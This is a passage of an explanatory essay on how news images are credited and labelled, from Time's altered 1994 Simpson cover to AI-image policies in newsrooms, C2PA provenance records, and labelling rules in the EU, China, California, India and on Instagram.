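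Gaines replied that neither Time nor Mahurin had intended any racial implication or suggestion of guilt, and he regretted the offence. He defended the picture as art that had raised a police mug shot to "an icon of tragedy". Mahurin later compared his work to theatre, and the Bronx Documentary Center's *OJ* quotes him: "Much like a stage director would lower the lights on a somber scene". The centre also reports that Time quietly replaced the cover on newsstands with the unaltered picture.

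According to the Bronx Documentary Center, Time had credited the cover as "Photo illustration for Time by Matt Mahurin". The Moscow Times found the credit in small type on the contents page. Gaines conceded in his column that if anything was wrong with the cover, it was that "it was not immediately apparent that this was a photo-illustration". He wrote that a reader could discover this only by turning to the contents page or by seeing the original mug shot at the start of the story.

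A magazine cover mostly reaches people who see it on a newsstand or a table and never open the magazine, so they miss any notice inside. Printing the genuine mug shot beside the article helped only careful readers who had already bought the issue. The cover credit was also easy to lose when the contents page moved to another medium, and it is missing from the text of the version that Time (1994) keeps online.

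The picture's appearance also undermined the credit. A mug shot is one of the plainest kinds of record. Police make it to identify someone, and viewers recognise it from the frontal pose and the booking number, both of which Mahurin kept. As Cohen and Meskin would expect, viewers' trust in mug shots extended to his altered version. Richard Smith, *Newsweek*'s editor, said that *Time* "didn't change it enough to make it clear it was an illustration". Spalenka's painting would have needed no notice to make that clear.

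Time's spokeswoman, Nancy Kearney, said the magazine wanted something different for its cover because the mug shot had already been so widely distributed. A reader who knew the original well might have spotted the changes. But familiarity probably made most people more likely to mistake the altered version for the original, because they recognised the famous police photograph and had no reason to study it. Merrill McLoughlin, an editor at *U.S. News & World Report*, thought the public would have taken Time's version for the real picture if *Newsweek* had not printed the original. *Newsweek*'s cover inadvertently served as a label by letting readers compare the two.

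The words "photo illustration" also probably wouldn't have explained much to a reader who found them. Gaines had to define the term in his column as "using photography as the basis for work in another medium", and even that definition doesn't tell a reader whether the artist changed the background or the face. A Time contents page from about a year later credits another cover as a "Digitally altered photograph" and names both the original photographer and the person who did the imaging. This credit is clearer, but it is still on the contents page.

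The evidence that readers took the cover as a record is incomplete. The people who protested knew that Mahurin had altered the picture, so their anger does not show how many other readers he deceived. Mahurin had already produced seven Time covers, including one of the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung two weeks earlier, and Time's editors may have assumed that readers knew his style. The evidence of confusion comes from the judgement of rival editors and Gaines's own admission. It is reasonably good evidence, since Gaines had a strong motive to insist that the credit was enough.

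A prominent label would have only partly met Smith's and Durniak's complaints, and it would not have met Chavis's. Labels correct the false belief that a camera recorded a scene, but they do little about the impression an illustration leaves. If Time had printed "photo illustration" in large letters beside Simpson's face, the cover would still have made a Black defendant look darker and more menacing.

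In a more general defence, Gaines argued that no news photograph is neutral, because photographers choose angles and editors choose which expression of a president to print. Time had provided an example that March. According to the Moscow Times, it had illustrated a story on the Whitewater affair, a controversy over the Clintons' property investments, with a months-old White House photograph of President Clinton and an aide. Time had darkened the photograph and cropped out the press secretary. Gaines was right that a permitted crop can mislead as much as a forbidden edit. However, he accepted in the same column that "only documentary authority makes photography of any value in the practice of journalism". That authority depends on readers being able to assume that the face in a news photograph is the one the camera recorded.

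### AI pictures in the illustration slot

AI pictures have entered journalism mainly as replacements for stock photographs, the generic images that agencies license for any suitable story. *The Visual AI Revolution That Isn't Yet*, a review by DW Innovation, a team at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), gives the familiar examples of a sad person at a rainy window for an article on depression and a figure in a black hoodie for one on hacking. Some editors think a picture made for the story is better than either.

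A few publishers named in the review openly illustrate articles with AI images. Editors at the Slovak newspaper *Dennik N* frequently use the image generator Midjourney and have discussed their strategy in public. The American news and opinion site The Bulwark also uses Midjourney openly, and the German weekly *Die Zeit* experiments with AI pictures and animations. These publishers are exceptions. In June 2022, *Cosmopolitan* published what it called the first AI-generated magazine cover, an astronaut on Mars, but few magazines followed. A comic-style AI picture of athletes in a 2025 *Manila Bulletin* story on the Southeast Asian Games drew criticism because real photographs were available.

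Interviews with editors and other staff in public and private Czech newsrooms suggest the same pattern (Lábová and Součková, 2025, *Synthetic Gaze*). Some avoided AI pictures entirely and others were keen, but they agreed that the pictures served mainly as illustrations and that newsrooms should label them clearly. Written rules ranged from vague or improvised to detailed. The interviews raised topics such as domestic violence, alcohol addiction, gender transition and forced migration, for which newsrooms often use symbolic pictures. A real photograph might expose the person in it.

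The researchers then asked an image generator to illustrate these topics. The pictures looked like stock photography, with vacant gazes and warm pastel colours, and they repeated stereotypes about gender and ethnicity. Lábová and Součková conclude that generated pictures continue the practices of stock photography. This weakens the common objection that the person in an AI illustration has nothing to do with the story, since the same is usually true of the model in a stock photograph.

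Dutch newsrooms were more hesitant. Astrid Vandendaele, a journalism scholar at Leiden University, and her colleagues interviewed dozens of photo editors, visual journalists, ombudspersons and AI experts. In June 2025, Vandendaele reported that national papers and broadcasters used AI pictures sparingly, while some regional outlets experimented more. Few newsrooms had written policies, and many decided case by case. One image editor wanted a charter, or at least a flow chart, showing when a newsroom may use a generated picture. Others feared that formal rules would restrict creativity or the freedom of the press.

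Her interviewees also disagreed about disclosure. Some thought a label could damage trust even when the picture was a harmless illustration, while others thought readers would eventually find out and resent not having been told. Vandendaele proposes labels for news images and a lighter treatment, footnotes, for explanatory graphics, which are not presented as showing an event. Audience surveys provide more direct evidence on this disagreement than interviews with editors.

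In the United States, the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, published a model AI policy for newsrooms and then had to extend it. One of the most common questions its staff heard from newsrooms was what their visual teams were allowed to do (Poynter, 2025). Some papers had already written their own rules. Under a *Miami Herald* rule quoted in Poynter (2023), the paper discloses its method when AI has generated all of a digital illustration's "central imagery". An artist who drew the main figure by hand and generated only the sky behind it might have nothing to disclose.

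*Risks and opportunities of stock, handout and AI-generated images*, the Reynolds Journalism Institute's January 2025 guidance for local newsrooms, asks editors to credit a picture's origin, for instance "Unsplash stock photo" or "AI-generated image via Leonardo.Ai". It also asks them to consider, before publishing, whether they are using the picture as illustration, satire or art, or presenting it as fact. If readers could misinterpret the picture, the institute advises editors to consider a clearer one or none. It applies this caution to stock photographs as well, since a generic photograph beside a report on a local problem can mislead readers about the place. A credit such as "AI-generated image" does not by itself remove that risk, because it describes the tool, and readers must still work out whether the picture shows their own street.

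Some newsrooms also try to reconstruct scenes that no camera could reach, and these pictures are harder to classify. DW is working on software that turns text, photographs and other material into 3D models of inaccessible places. A reporter might find a secret prison in satellite images and use a former prisoner's description to model a cell. Such a model, like the collision image that ten witnesses approved, is meant to show something real, so calling it an "illustration" would understate its purpose. Jaemark Tordecilla avoided this problem in his AI-assisted version of Sheila Coronel's account of a hired killer in the Philippines by generating abstract pictures that no reader could mistake for photographs of the killings.

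Newsrooms sometimes need to print an AI picture because the picture is the news. In March 2024 the BBC reported that supporters of Donald Trump were circulating AI-generated pictures of him with Black voters. The Markup's editor, Sisi Wei, compared how outlets handled the pictures. The BBC laid a red bar and the word "FALSE" over the picture, *The Guardian* used "FAKE", and *The Washington Post* wrote "AI-GENERATED FAKE PHOTO". The *New York Post* explained this only in an ordinary caption, while AP and the *Los Angeles Times* reported the story without the pictures.

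Wei found "FALSE" and "FAKE" confusing, because a reader might think that someone had edited Trump into a real photograph. She preferred the *Post*'s wording, which covers both how the image was made and the deceit. She also proposed a stricter standard than "clearly label", the phrase used in both AP's and The Markup's policies. Under hers, someone who glances at a picture for one or two seconds should come away with the right impression, without help from the caption, headline or article. Time's credit would have fallen far short of this standard, while a drawing of a lonely diner would meet it without a label.

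### Newsrooms that refuse AI pictures

DW's former editor-in-chief, Manuela Kasper-Claridge, wrote in 2023 that the broadcaster saw "no value in publishing photorealistic images generated by AI". The Dutch public broadcaster NOS went further after it mistakenly aired an AI-generated penguin. Its deputy editor-in-chief wrote that every image in its news broadcast must be real, "even an illustrative background photo".

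Those who refuse AI images mostly worry that they will make people doubt other pictures. DW Innovation describes a news photograph as an assurance that "this happened, someone was there, this is evidence", and argues that the spread of convincing fabrications makes genuine photographs easier to dismiss. The Reynolds Journalism Institute warns that an AI picture beside one article may lead readers to suspect the photographs in a publication's other articles. John Smock, who directs photojournalism at CUNY's journalism school, accepts AI for marketing and illustrations but warns newsrooms against helping to undermine their own credibility. World Press Photo, which runs an annual contest, considered admitting AI images to a category for experimental work in 2023 but dropped the idea after photojournalists protested on similar grounds.

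DW Innovation adds that generators reproduce the biases of their training data, so a picture of a particular neighbourhood or community may repeat stereotypes that journalists have tried to correct. This concern applies as much to generated drawings as to photorealistic pictures, whereas the argument about evidence is much weaker for a picture that nobody could mistake for a photograph. DW's 2023 statement singles out photorealistic images, which fits the argument about evidence.

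Not every refusal rests on principle. Vandendaele attributes much of the Dutch caution to uncertainty and a lack of expertise, and DW Innovation allows that some of the restraint may be inertia. NOS's rule clearly helps viewers, who don't have to work out which pictures in a bulletin are records. But a genuine stock photograph would also satisfy the rule, even though it records nothing about the story beside it.

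## Marks that say how an image was made

The EU, China and California now require companies that offer AI image generators to mark what those tools produce, whatever people later use the images for. The most detailed mark in wide use is C2PA's signed provenance record. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested ten popular AI tools in September and found such a record in files from six.

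### How a C2PA record works

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of its technical specification, describes how software builds this record, which C2PA calls a manifest. Suppose a designer asks an image generator for a photorealistic picture of a flooded high street. The generator's software first writes statements about the picture, called assertions. One contains the picture's fingerprint, or hash, and another lists the actions that produced it. The software then writes a "claim" containing a hash of every assertion, signs the claim, and puts the manifest into the image file. Because the picture and the list of actions have separate hashes, a program that finds a mismatch can tell which one has changed.

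The signature also identifies the signer, typically the company that makes the camera or program. C2PA maintains a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts, much as web browsers do for websites. A viewer can use the signature to check that nobody has changed the signer's description, but still has to trust that the signer described the process correctly.

In version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, each entry in the list of actions names an operation, such as "cropped", "placed" (for adding one picture to another) or "published". The list must begin with "created" if the software made something new, or "opened" if it started from an existing file. When a photojournalist takes a picture with a C2PA camera, the camera writes a manifest that begins with "created". If an editor then crops the picture and darkens its edges, the editing program adds a second manifest, which begins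 with "opened", points back to the camera's manifest, and lists the two changes.

This history can have gaps. Under C2PA, readers may assume other changes took place unless the software marks its list of actions as complete. Later editors may also remove some assertions from earlier manifests, for instance to protect personal information, but not the list of actions.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4, explains how the record can also show where in a picture someone used AI. In its example, an editor uses a generative tool to remove a tree from the background of a photograph. The program records the position and size of the altered rectangle in pixels, so a viewing tool can outline that area. This gives viewers much more information than a single label for the whole picture, but recording the region is optional,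 and some editing programs don't work with clearly defined regions.

### The source-type vocabulary

A program that creates a picture must also record a "digital source type", a standard term for how the picture was made. Most of these terms come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), the news industry's standards body. The vocabulary dates from 2008 and originally described how a photograph was scanned into a computer. In 2022 IPTC added terms for AI-made media. It recommends that image generators write the appropriate term into a file's ordinary metadata or into a C2PA manifest.

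IPTC's *Digital Source Type* has about twenty terms. Five of them cover most of the pictures discussed so far, and the right-hand column below shows which term would apply to each picture.

| IPTC's name | Identifier in the file | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital capture sampled from real life | digitalCapture | A camera or similar device recorded a real scene | Reuters's photographs of the Trishuli area |
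| Created using Generative AI | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model produced the picture | The fake Trishuli pictures; the dinner-table drawing |
| Edited using Generative AI | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone used an AI model to extend, correct or enhance existing material | A news photograph with one person erased by a generative tool |
| Composite including generative AI elements | compositeSynthetic | A mix of elements, at least one of them AI-made | A magazine collage with one generated figure |
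| Composite of captured elements | compositeCapture | A mix of elements that all came from real life | Brian Walski's combined frames from Basra |

When IPTC proposed the AI terms, it explained that they describe only how a picture was made, not the intent behind it, so it left out the word "deepfake". In September 2024 it removed two terms that required judgement. It retired "original media with minor human edits", which had the example of a retouched photograph in a magazine, because people disagree about which edits are minor. It replaced "digital art" to avoid having to decide what counts as art.

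These choices make the terms easy for software to apply, since a program can record whether it ran an AI model but can't reliably tell whether an edit was minor. They also prevent the terms from distinguishing a deceptive picture from an open illustration. Walski sent his composite to his editors as a news photograph, while The Markup printed an obvious collage of overlapping photographs as a photo illustration. The term "composite of captured elements" would cover both. The "minor edits" term might have applied to the changes to *Time*'s Simpson cover, which were technically small but still misled readers about what they were looking at.

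### The missing field for purpose

Newer versions of C2PA can record much more about AI use than a source type. The July 2026 guide describes an "AI disclosure" assertion that must give the type of model and can add its name, an identifier, a scientific subject area and the degree of human oversight. Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto*, a code file for this assertion, lists three levels of oversight: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. None of these fields indicates whether the picture is an illustration or a record of an event.

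Other fields come closer. An action can have a "reason", but version 2.2 defines only four standard reasons, and all of them explain why someone removed information. An action can also have a free-text description, and the specification's example is "Paintbrush tool". Companies can add their own fields, so a newspaper could write "illustration" into every generated picture it publishes, but other programs would not be set up to find or display that field.

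The prompt might also incidentally show the image's purpose. C2PA lets a generator store the user's instructions in the manifest, and a request for "a drawing to go with a column about loneliness" is fairly clear evidence that the image is an illustration. But many prompts describe only the scene, and C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information, which is a good reason to leave them out.

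Adding a standard field for purpose would be technically simple. LeeYouk and a colleague built a prototype social media feed that lets people who post a picture state why they used AI for each part of it. Fifteen viewers tried the feed and used these explanations to judge how trustworthy posts were, but thinking well of the disclosure did not consistently make them trust the scene in the picture. Their caution was reasonable, because someone passing off an invented flood as real could also fill in the purpose field, and no software could check the answer.

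### One file with two uses

Suppose a magazine buys the picture of the flooded high street and prints it above an essay on insurance, with the caption "AI-generated illustration". Its website uses the original file with the manifest intact. A week later, a reader saves the file and posts it on another site with the name of a real town and the words "last night". The second site does not alter the file either.

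A check of either copy will show a valid signature from the generator's company and the source type "Created using Generative AI". The results are identical because the hoaxer changed only the words around the picture, and the manifest covers only the file. Even if the manifest had a purpose field, it would contain "illustration" in both copies, because it would describe what the magazine intended.

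The origin record is still much more useful in the second case. A viewer who learns that an AI model made the picture knows that no camera recorded this flood and can reject the post, whereas the magazine's readers already know from the caption that the scene is invented. Whether a mark of origin corrects a false belief depends on what someone has led viewers to believe.

If the hoaxer had instead used a signed photograph of a flood in another country, it would have passed every check as a "digital capture". The date in the record might expose the trick, but only to someone who checked the date. A camera can also sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI picture, because the camera did take that photograph.

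Under one of C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should avoid "value judgments" about provenance data and check only that the data belongs to the file, has the right form and is free of tampering. C2PA does not present its signatures as proof that a scene is real. Its glossary similarly defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as unaltered. Most people use the word more broadly, so a badge reading "authentic" would probably lead them to believe more than the signature supports.

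Some critics doubt that the system reliably achieves even its narrower aim. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short paper summarising a technical study of the C2PA specifications, calls the standard promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, warning that premature reliance could mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

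### Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on their systems' image, audio, video and text output. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article does not specify C2PA or any other technique.

The duty applies equally to the dinner-table drawing and the fake flood. The Act treats them differently only in Article 50(4), which separately requires publishers to disclose deep fakes.

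Under the main exception to Article 50(2), a provider need not mark output to the extent that its system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the Commission's July 2026 guidelines treat cropping, colour adjustment, compression and rescaling as standard edits. Removing, replacing or inserting objects goes beyond standard editing, as does modifying a face.

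This is close to the line the Associated Press draws for news photographs, where staff may adjust tones but may not add or remove content. But AP applies its rule to pictures it offers as records. Article 50(2) also applies when an advertising designer uses AI to erase a lamp post from behind a bottle of perfume, even though nobody relies on the advertisement to learn about the street. Small corrections are harder to classify. Removing a speck of sensor dust changes nothing in the scene, but some editing programs now do it with the same generative tool that can erase a person.

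Providers of systems already on the market when the duty began in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Older generators could therefore lawfully produce unmarked images in the EU throughout the autumn, and those images remain in circulation.

### China's labelling measures

China requires both hidden and visible marks. Its *Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September that year. Companies offering AI generation services must label the content as AI-made in the file's metadata and include the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks.

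For images, providers of the services listed in China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" must also add a noticeable visible label in a suitable place. The risk of confusing the public helps determine which services are on the list. Providers do not assess that risk for each picture, so they must label an obvious cartoon as well as a realistic street scene.

Under Article 9, a user can ask the provider for a picture without the visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The picture must still carry the metadata label. Anyone who then publishes it online must declare that it is AI-made and use the platform's labelling function.

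This route would let an illustrator obtain a clean picture for a magazine layout, but the rule does not depend on the illustrator's purpose. A hoaxer could make the same request and ignore the duty to declare. The provider's log would then help the authorities find the hoaxer, but it would not warn people who saw the post before then.

Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload and word their notices according to the evidence. If the metadata identifies a picture as AI-made, the platform tells viewers that it is. If only the user has declared it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the picture as suspected AI-made. The wording reflects confidence about the picture's origin, so a drawing with intact metadata gets the firmest notice, while a realistic fake whose maker has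 deleted the metadata gets the weakest, or none.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must build a hidden disclosure into every image, video or audio file their systems create or alter. Where technically feasible and reasonable, this disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool that can detect their own marks. They must give users the option of a visible disclosure, but both an illustrator and someone making a fake news picture can decline it.

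A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed these duties from January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's began. It also extended the law to other companies. From 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute and let users inspect it. They may not knowingly remove that data where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, manufacturers of new cameras and phones must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they capture.

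The camera rule may be the most useful one for evidentiary images, because people who want others to believe a genuine photograph have a reason to keep its record. Marks on AI output help viewers reject a fake only if the marks survive, and anyone planning a hoax has an incentive to remove them. But the camera rule covers only new devices, so it will take years to matter, and photographers in danger may have good reasons to switch the record off.

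### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In February 2024 the Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company to rely more on labels and less on removing manipulated media. In April Meta announced a "Made with AI" label for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, to begin in May. Meta would apply the label when users disclosed AI content or when its systems found industry-standard signals of AI in the file, such as IPTC metadata or C2PA records.

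Photographers soon found the label on their own photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, saw it on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film decades earlier. He told TechCrunch he suspected the cause was a change in how Adobe's cropping tool saved files. The label also appeared on a photograph of the Kolkata Knight Riders cricket team celebrating their Indian Premier League win. When the photography site PetaPixel tested Photoshop, removing a tiny speck with the AI-based Generative Fill tool triggered the label, but making the same correction with older retouching tools did not.

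The photographers' main complaint was that the label misdescribed their work. Viewers could easily take "Made with AI" to mean that no camera had been involved, and news and documentary photographers depend on people believing that their pictures came from one. The same correction also got a different label depending on which tool the photographer used, so viewers couldn't use the label to judge how faithful the picture was.

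The signals in the files may have been correct. IPTC had introduced a separate term for AI-edited pictures in July 2023, almost a year before the label appeared. A platform could have distinguished a photograph with a speck removed from an entirely generated scene, at least where the editing program had used the right term, but Meta labeled both "Made with AI".

On 1 July 2024 Meta conceded that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", citing minor retouching as an example. It changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. The new label no longer implied that AI had made the whole picture, but it gave viewers less information unless they clicked. In September Meta kept the visible label for content that AI had generated and moved the notice for content that people had only edited with AI into the post's menu.

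This change dealt with the photographers' complaint, but it made the label's placement depend more on the amount of AI in the picture than on the risk of deception. In 2006 Adnan Hajj added smoke to a real photograph of Beirut by copying parts of the image. If he had used a generative tool, the September rule would have treated the result as an edited photograph and put the notice in the menu. The lonely dinner-table drawing, which nobody could mistake for a record, would have carried the visible label. When Rijsbosch and colleagues examined Instagram in August 2026, 60% of the AI labels were directly visible, and the others appeared only in the post's description.

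### How often platforms label marked images

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran two tests on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In the first, they asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools produced only one of the two, which left 17 files. On 21 September 2026 the researchers posted the files from an empty account, putting only the videos on YouTube. After 24 hours they recorded which posts the platforms had labeled automatically.

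The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, which is the 61% that LeeYouk cites. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Two files from the tool Luma carried a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Leaving them out raises the rate slightly, to 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%, so missing marks explain few of the failures. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried metadata, a valid C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. X missed both files from CapCut, which also had valid C2PA records.

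When the researchers downloaded the posts, Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their own marks, but the platforms had stripped most others. Only TikTok consistently added a C2PA record of its own label to the files. Someone who downloads a picture from one platform and posts it on another may therefore pass on less provenance data than the original had, without trying to hide anything.

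This test favoured the platforms because the researchers had left every mark in place. It was also small enough that a few more or fewer labels would have changed the platforms' ranking, and all the uploads came from one account within a short time.

The second test covered posts by ordinary users. In late August the researchers collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen of the keywords concerned subjects where fakes could do public harm, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five concerned AI itself, such as "madewithai". Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 from the first group of keywords and 100 from the second.

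They judged each post as a viewer with limited digital skills would after watching it once at normal speed, and counted it as a deepfake if it met the criteria in the Commission's July guidelines. They found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts on risky subjects, and 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Across all deepfakes in the sample with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

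The 33% figure comes from only 43 posts, so the true rate for such content could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. If platforms miss those too, the real rate is lower. But a few posts in which the researchers found no clear signs carried a platform label, which suggests that platforms can sometimes read marks that people cannot see. The audit does not cover posts that platforms had already removed.

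Platforms labelled AI content much more often when the researchers had found it by searching for AI keywords. The researchers suggest that people who tag their posts with these keywords may also be more willing to use the platform's label, or less likely to strip the marks from their files. Either explanation would mean that labels based on origin work best when people aren't trying to hide that origin.

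## Rules that ask whether an image looks real

Under a realism test, an AI image needs a label if a viewer could mistake it for a real photograph. India's rules on synthetic media work roughly this way, as do those of Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. South Korea's AI law has a stricter duty for output that looks real. Because a realism test exempts most drawings and cartoons, it comes closer than an origin test to separating records from illustrations, but it doesn't consider what anyone claims the image shows.

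### India's definition

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026. The changes, which took effect ten days later, concern "synthetically generated information". The government portal Vikaspedia gives the full definition in *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. The term covers sound, images and video created or altered by computer so that the result "appears to be real, authentic or true". It must also portray a person or event in a way that is, or is likely to seem, "indistinguishable from a natural person" or a real event.

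The fake Trishuli pictures meet both conditions, and the dinner-table drawing meets neither. The second condition also leaves out some realistic pictures. If a travel company generated a photorealistic view of an empty valley to sell holidays there, the picture would portray no person and arguably no event.

The definition is wider in one respect than those in most rules on AI images, because it covers any alteration by computer. It would include Brian Walski's 2003 composite of the soldier at Basra, which he made by hand on a laptop. The composite appeared to show a real moment, and viewers could not distinguish it from one.

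The ministry's draft of October 2025 had only the first condition, worded as whether content "reasonably appears" authentic or true. Law School Policy Review (2025) objected that this was subjective and could catch satire and minor edits. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, urged the government to look beyond "AI or not-AI" at how people create, disclose and use content. The final text adds the "indistinguishable" condition and a list of exclusions, which address part of this criticism. The definition is still subjective because it does not say whose perception counts, so a picture editor and someone glancing at a phone could judge the same image differently.

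### India's exclusions for editing and illustration

The first exclusion covers routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction and compression. According to the Indian law firm JSA (2026), it applies only if the edit does not "materially alter, distort or misrepresent" the substance, context or meaning of the material. Darkening a picture is technically simple, but the darkening of O.J. Simpson's face on *Time*'s cover would be hard to excuse under this wording. Another exclusion covers changes that make material more accessible, such as subtitles and audio descriptions.

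The exclusion that matters most for illustrations covers documents and teaching materials, but two summaries describe it differently. JSA lists the good-faith creation of documents, training materials and research outputs, "or illustrative, hypothetical, draft, template-based or conceptual content". The FAQ in MeitY's *IT (Intermediary Guidelines & Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* instead refers to educational and training materials that *use* illustrative or hypothetical content.

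If a hospital generates a photorealistic picture of a tired nurse for a staff manual on fatigue, the exclusion covers it on either reading. If a newspaper prints the same picture above a health column, JSA's wording would probably still exempt it as illustrative content, but the ministry's might not, because a column is not training material. The ministry's answers are guidance without legal force, so they don't settle the matter. ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*, a report by the news agency PTI, describes the exemption as covering educational purposes, clarity and technical changes "without misrepresentation". That would favour the newspaper if the column made clear that the nurse was invented.

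The exclusion does not apply if the result is a false document or false electronic record. An accounting teacher can generate a sample invoice for a class. If someone generates the same invoice in a real company's name and sends it out for payment, it becomes a forgery. The two invoices could look identical, so here the Indian rules depend on what an invoice is presented as.

What an image purports to be also matters for content that the rules prohibit outright. The ministry expects online services to use technical measures against fabricated identity papers, certificates and official letters, and against fabricated recordings of riots or attacks that never took place. Labeling this content does not make it lawful. But the ministry lists a realistic reconstruction of a real riot as an example of synthetic content, so a broadcaster could publish one with a label.

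The duty to label falls on companies. A service that lets people make synthetic content must add a prominent label and permanent identifying metadata, and may not offer a way to remove them. Before a large social media platform publishes a post, it must ask whether the content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the post if it is.

The ministry's example of such a question is "AI-generated: Yes/No". This is much easier to answer than a question containing the legal definition, but it is about the image's origin. A designer who uploads the dinner-table drawing and answers truthfully will say yes, and the drawing may get a label that the definition does not require. Platforms have little reason to correct this, because a platform that knowingly fails to act on unlawful synthetic content is treated as having failed in its legal duty of care, while an unnecessary label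 does it almost no harm.

### Instagram's rule of 2 December 2026

Instagram explained its new rule in a post for creators, *Evolving our approach to labeling AI-generated content*. In a passage quoted in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026), Instagram wrote that people who come across content that seems real "want to know whether it was made with AI". A still image needs a label if someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo", according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. The rule also covers realistic video and audio, and applies to Facebook and Threads.

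The requirement to label still images is new. An earlier help page from Meta required labels for photorealistic video and realistic audio but stated that the requirement "does not apply to images". Under that page, a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market needed a label, while an image of a person riding a bull did not. Users who shared the Trishuli pair on Instagram in August 2026 therefore broke no labelling rule, though Meta's systems could still add a label if they found signs of AI in the file.

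Instagram's rule exempts clearly stylised content, such as cartoons and animation. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions the AI-animated soap operas about quarrelling fruit that have spread on social media, which Instagram will leave alone because nobody could think them real. The rule also exempts minor AI edits, such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction. These are kinds of edit, whereas India's exclusion depends on whether an edit changes the meaning. Instagram's approach is easier for users to follow, but a beauty filter that hides a bruise in a picture of an alleged assault would change what the picture proves.

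If Instagram detects a realistic AI post without a label, it stops recommending the post in Explore, suggested Reels and people's feeds, though the account's followers can still see it. Accounts that repeatedly omit the label can lose recommendations altogether. Instagram notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. KBY Technologies cites an estimate that most reviews should finish within a few days, which may be too late for a news photographer whose picture was mistakenly restricted.

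The penalty hurts small accounts more than large ones. A new account with forty followers depends on recommendations for almost all its viewers, so it loses most of its audience without them, but an account with two million followers can post a fake image of a flood without a label and still reach many people.

Instagram has tried to remove the main reason for hiding AI use by promising that a label will not reduce a post's reach. It has also begun warning users before they post if it or its editing app, Edits, finds signs of AI in a file. Users can tap the notice to see which signals the app found and, when available, which tool added them. This should help people who did not realise that an editing program had used AI.

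The notices are only as reliable as the signals in the file, and Meta concedes that it is "not possible to label every AI-generated image, video, or audio". The label can also be applied by mistake. *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that in September users said it had appeared on pictures they had edited with ordinary tools such as Canva's background remover. Under the December rule, a creator could lose recommendations because of such an error, as well as having the image mislabeled.

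Instagram applies an origin test as well as a realism test. It can add the label automatically when it finds AI signals, so an AI cartoon with intact metadata may get one even though its maker did not have to add it. The label's wording always refers to origin. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) that the label on posts made by AI will change from "AI info" to "AI content". Either label would look the same on a newspaper's picture of a tired nurse and on a fake picture of a named hospital after a bombing.

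### "Captured with a camera"

Instagram introduced a second label, "Captured with a camera", on the same day. Like California's camera rule, it serves people who want viewers to believe a genuine photograph. It covers only photos and videos taken with Instagram's own camera, though InternetUA reports that pictures from other apps will follow. The label does not affect a post's reach, and Instagram warns that a post without it is not necessarily AI-made.

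Phone and camera makers are building the records that a wider version of this label would need. In September 2026, Apple announced that the iPhone 18 Pro can sign a picture's pixel data at the moment of capture, a feature it calls Reference Image. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that WITNESS, which he directs, began building similar tools about fifteen years earlier because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Those who had filmed it needed a way to respond. The false claims that suffering in Gaza was staged show that this need remains.

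Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a separate check that uses 3D information to test whether the camera faced a real three-dimensional subject or a picture on a screen. As of December 2026, the system works only for still pictures.

Even with both checks, the label covers only the camera's part in making the picture. A stock photograph of a model posing as an exhausted nurse could qualify for it. If that photograph ran above a report on a particular hospital, the label might make it more misleading, because readers could take the label as confirmation that the woman works there.

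### YouTube, TikTok and South Korea

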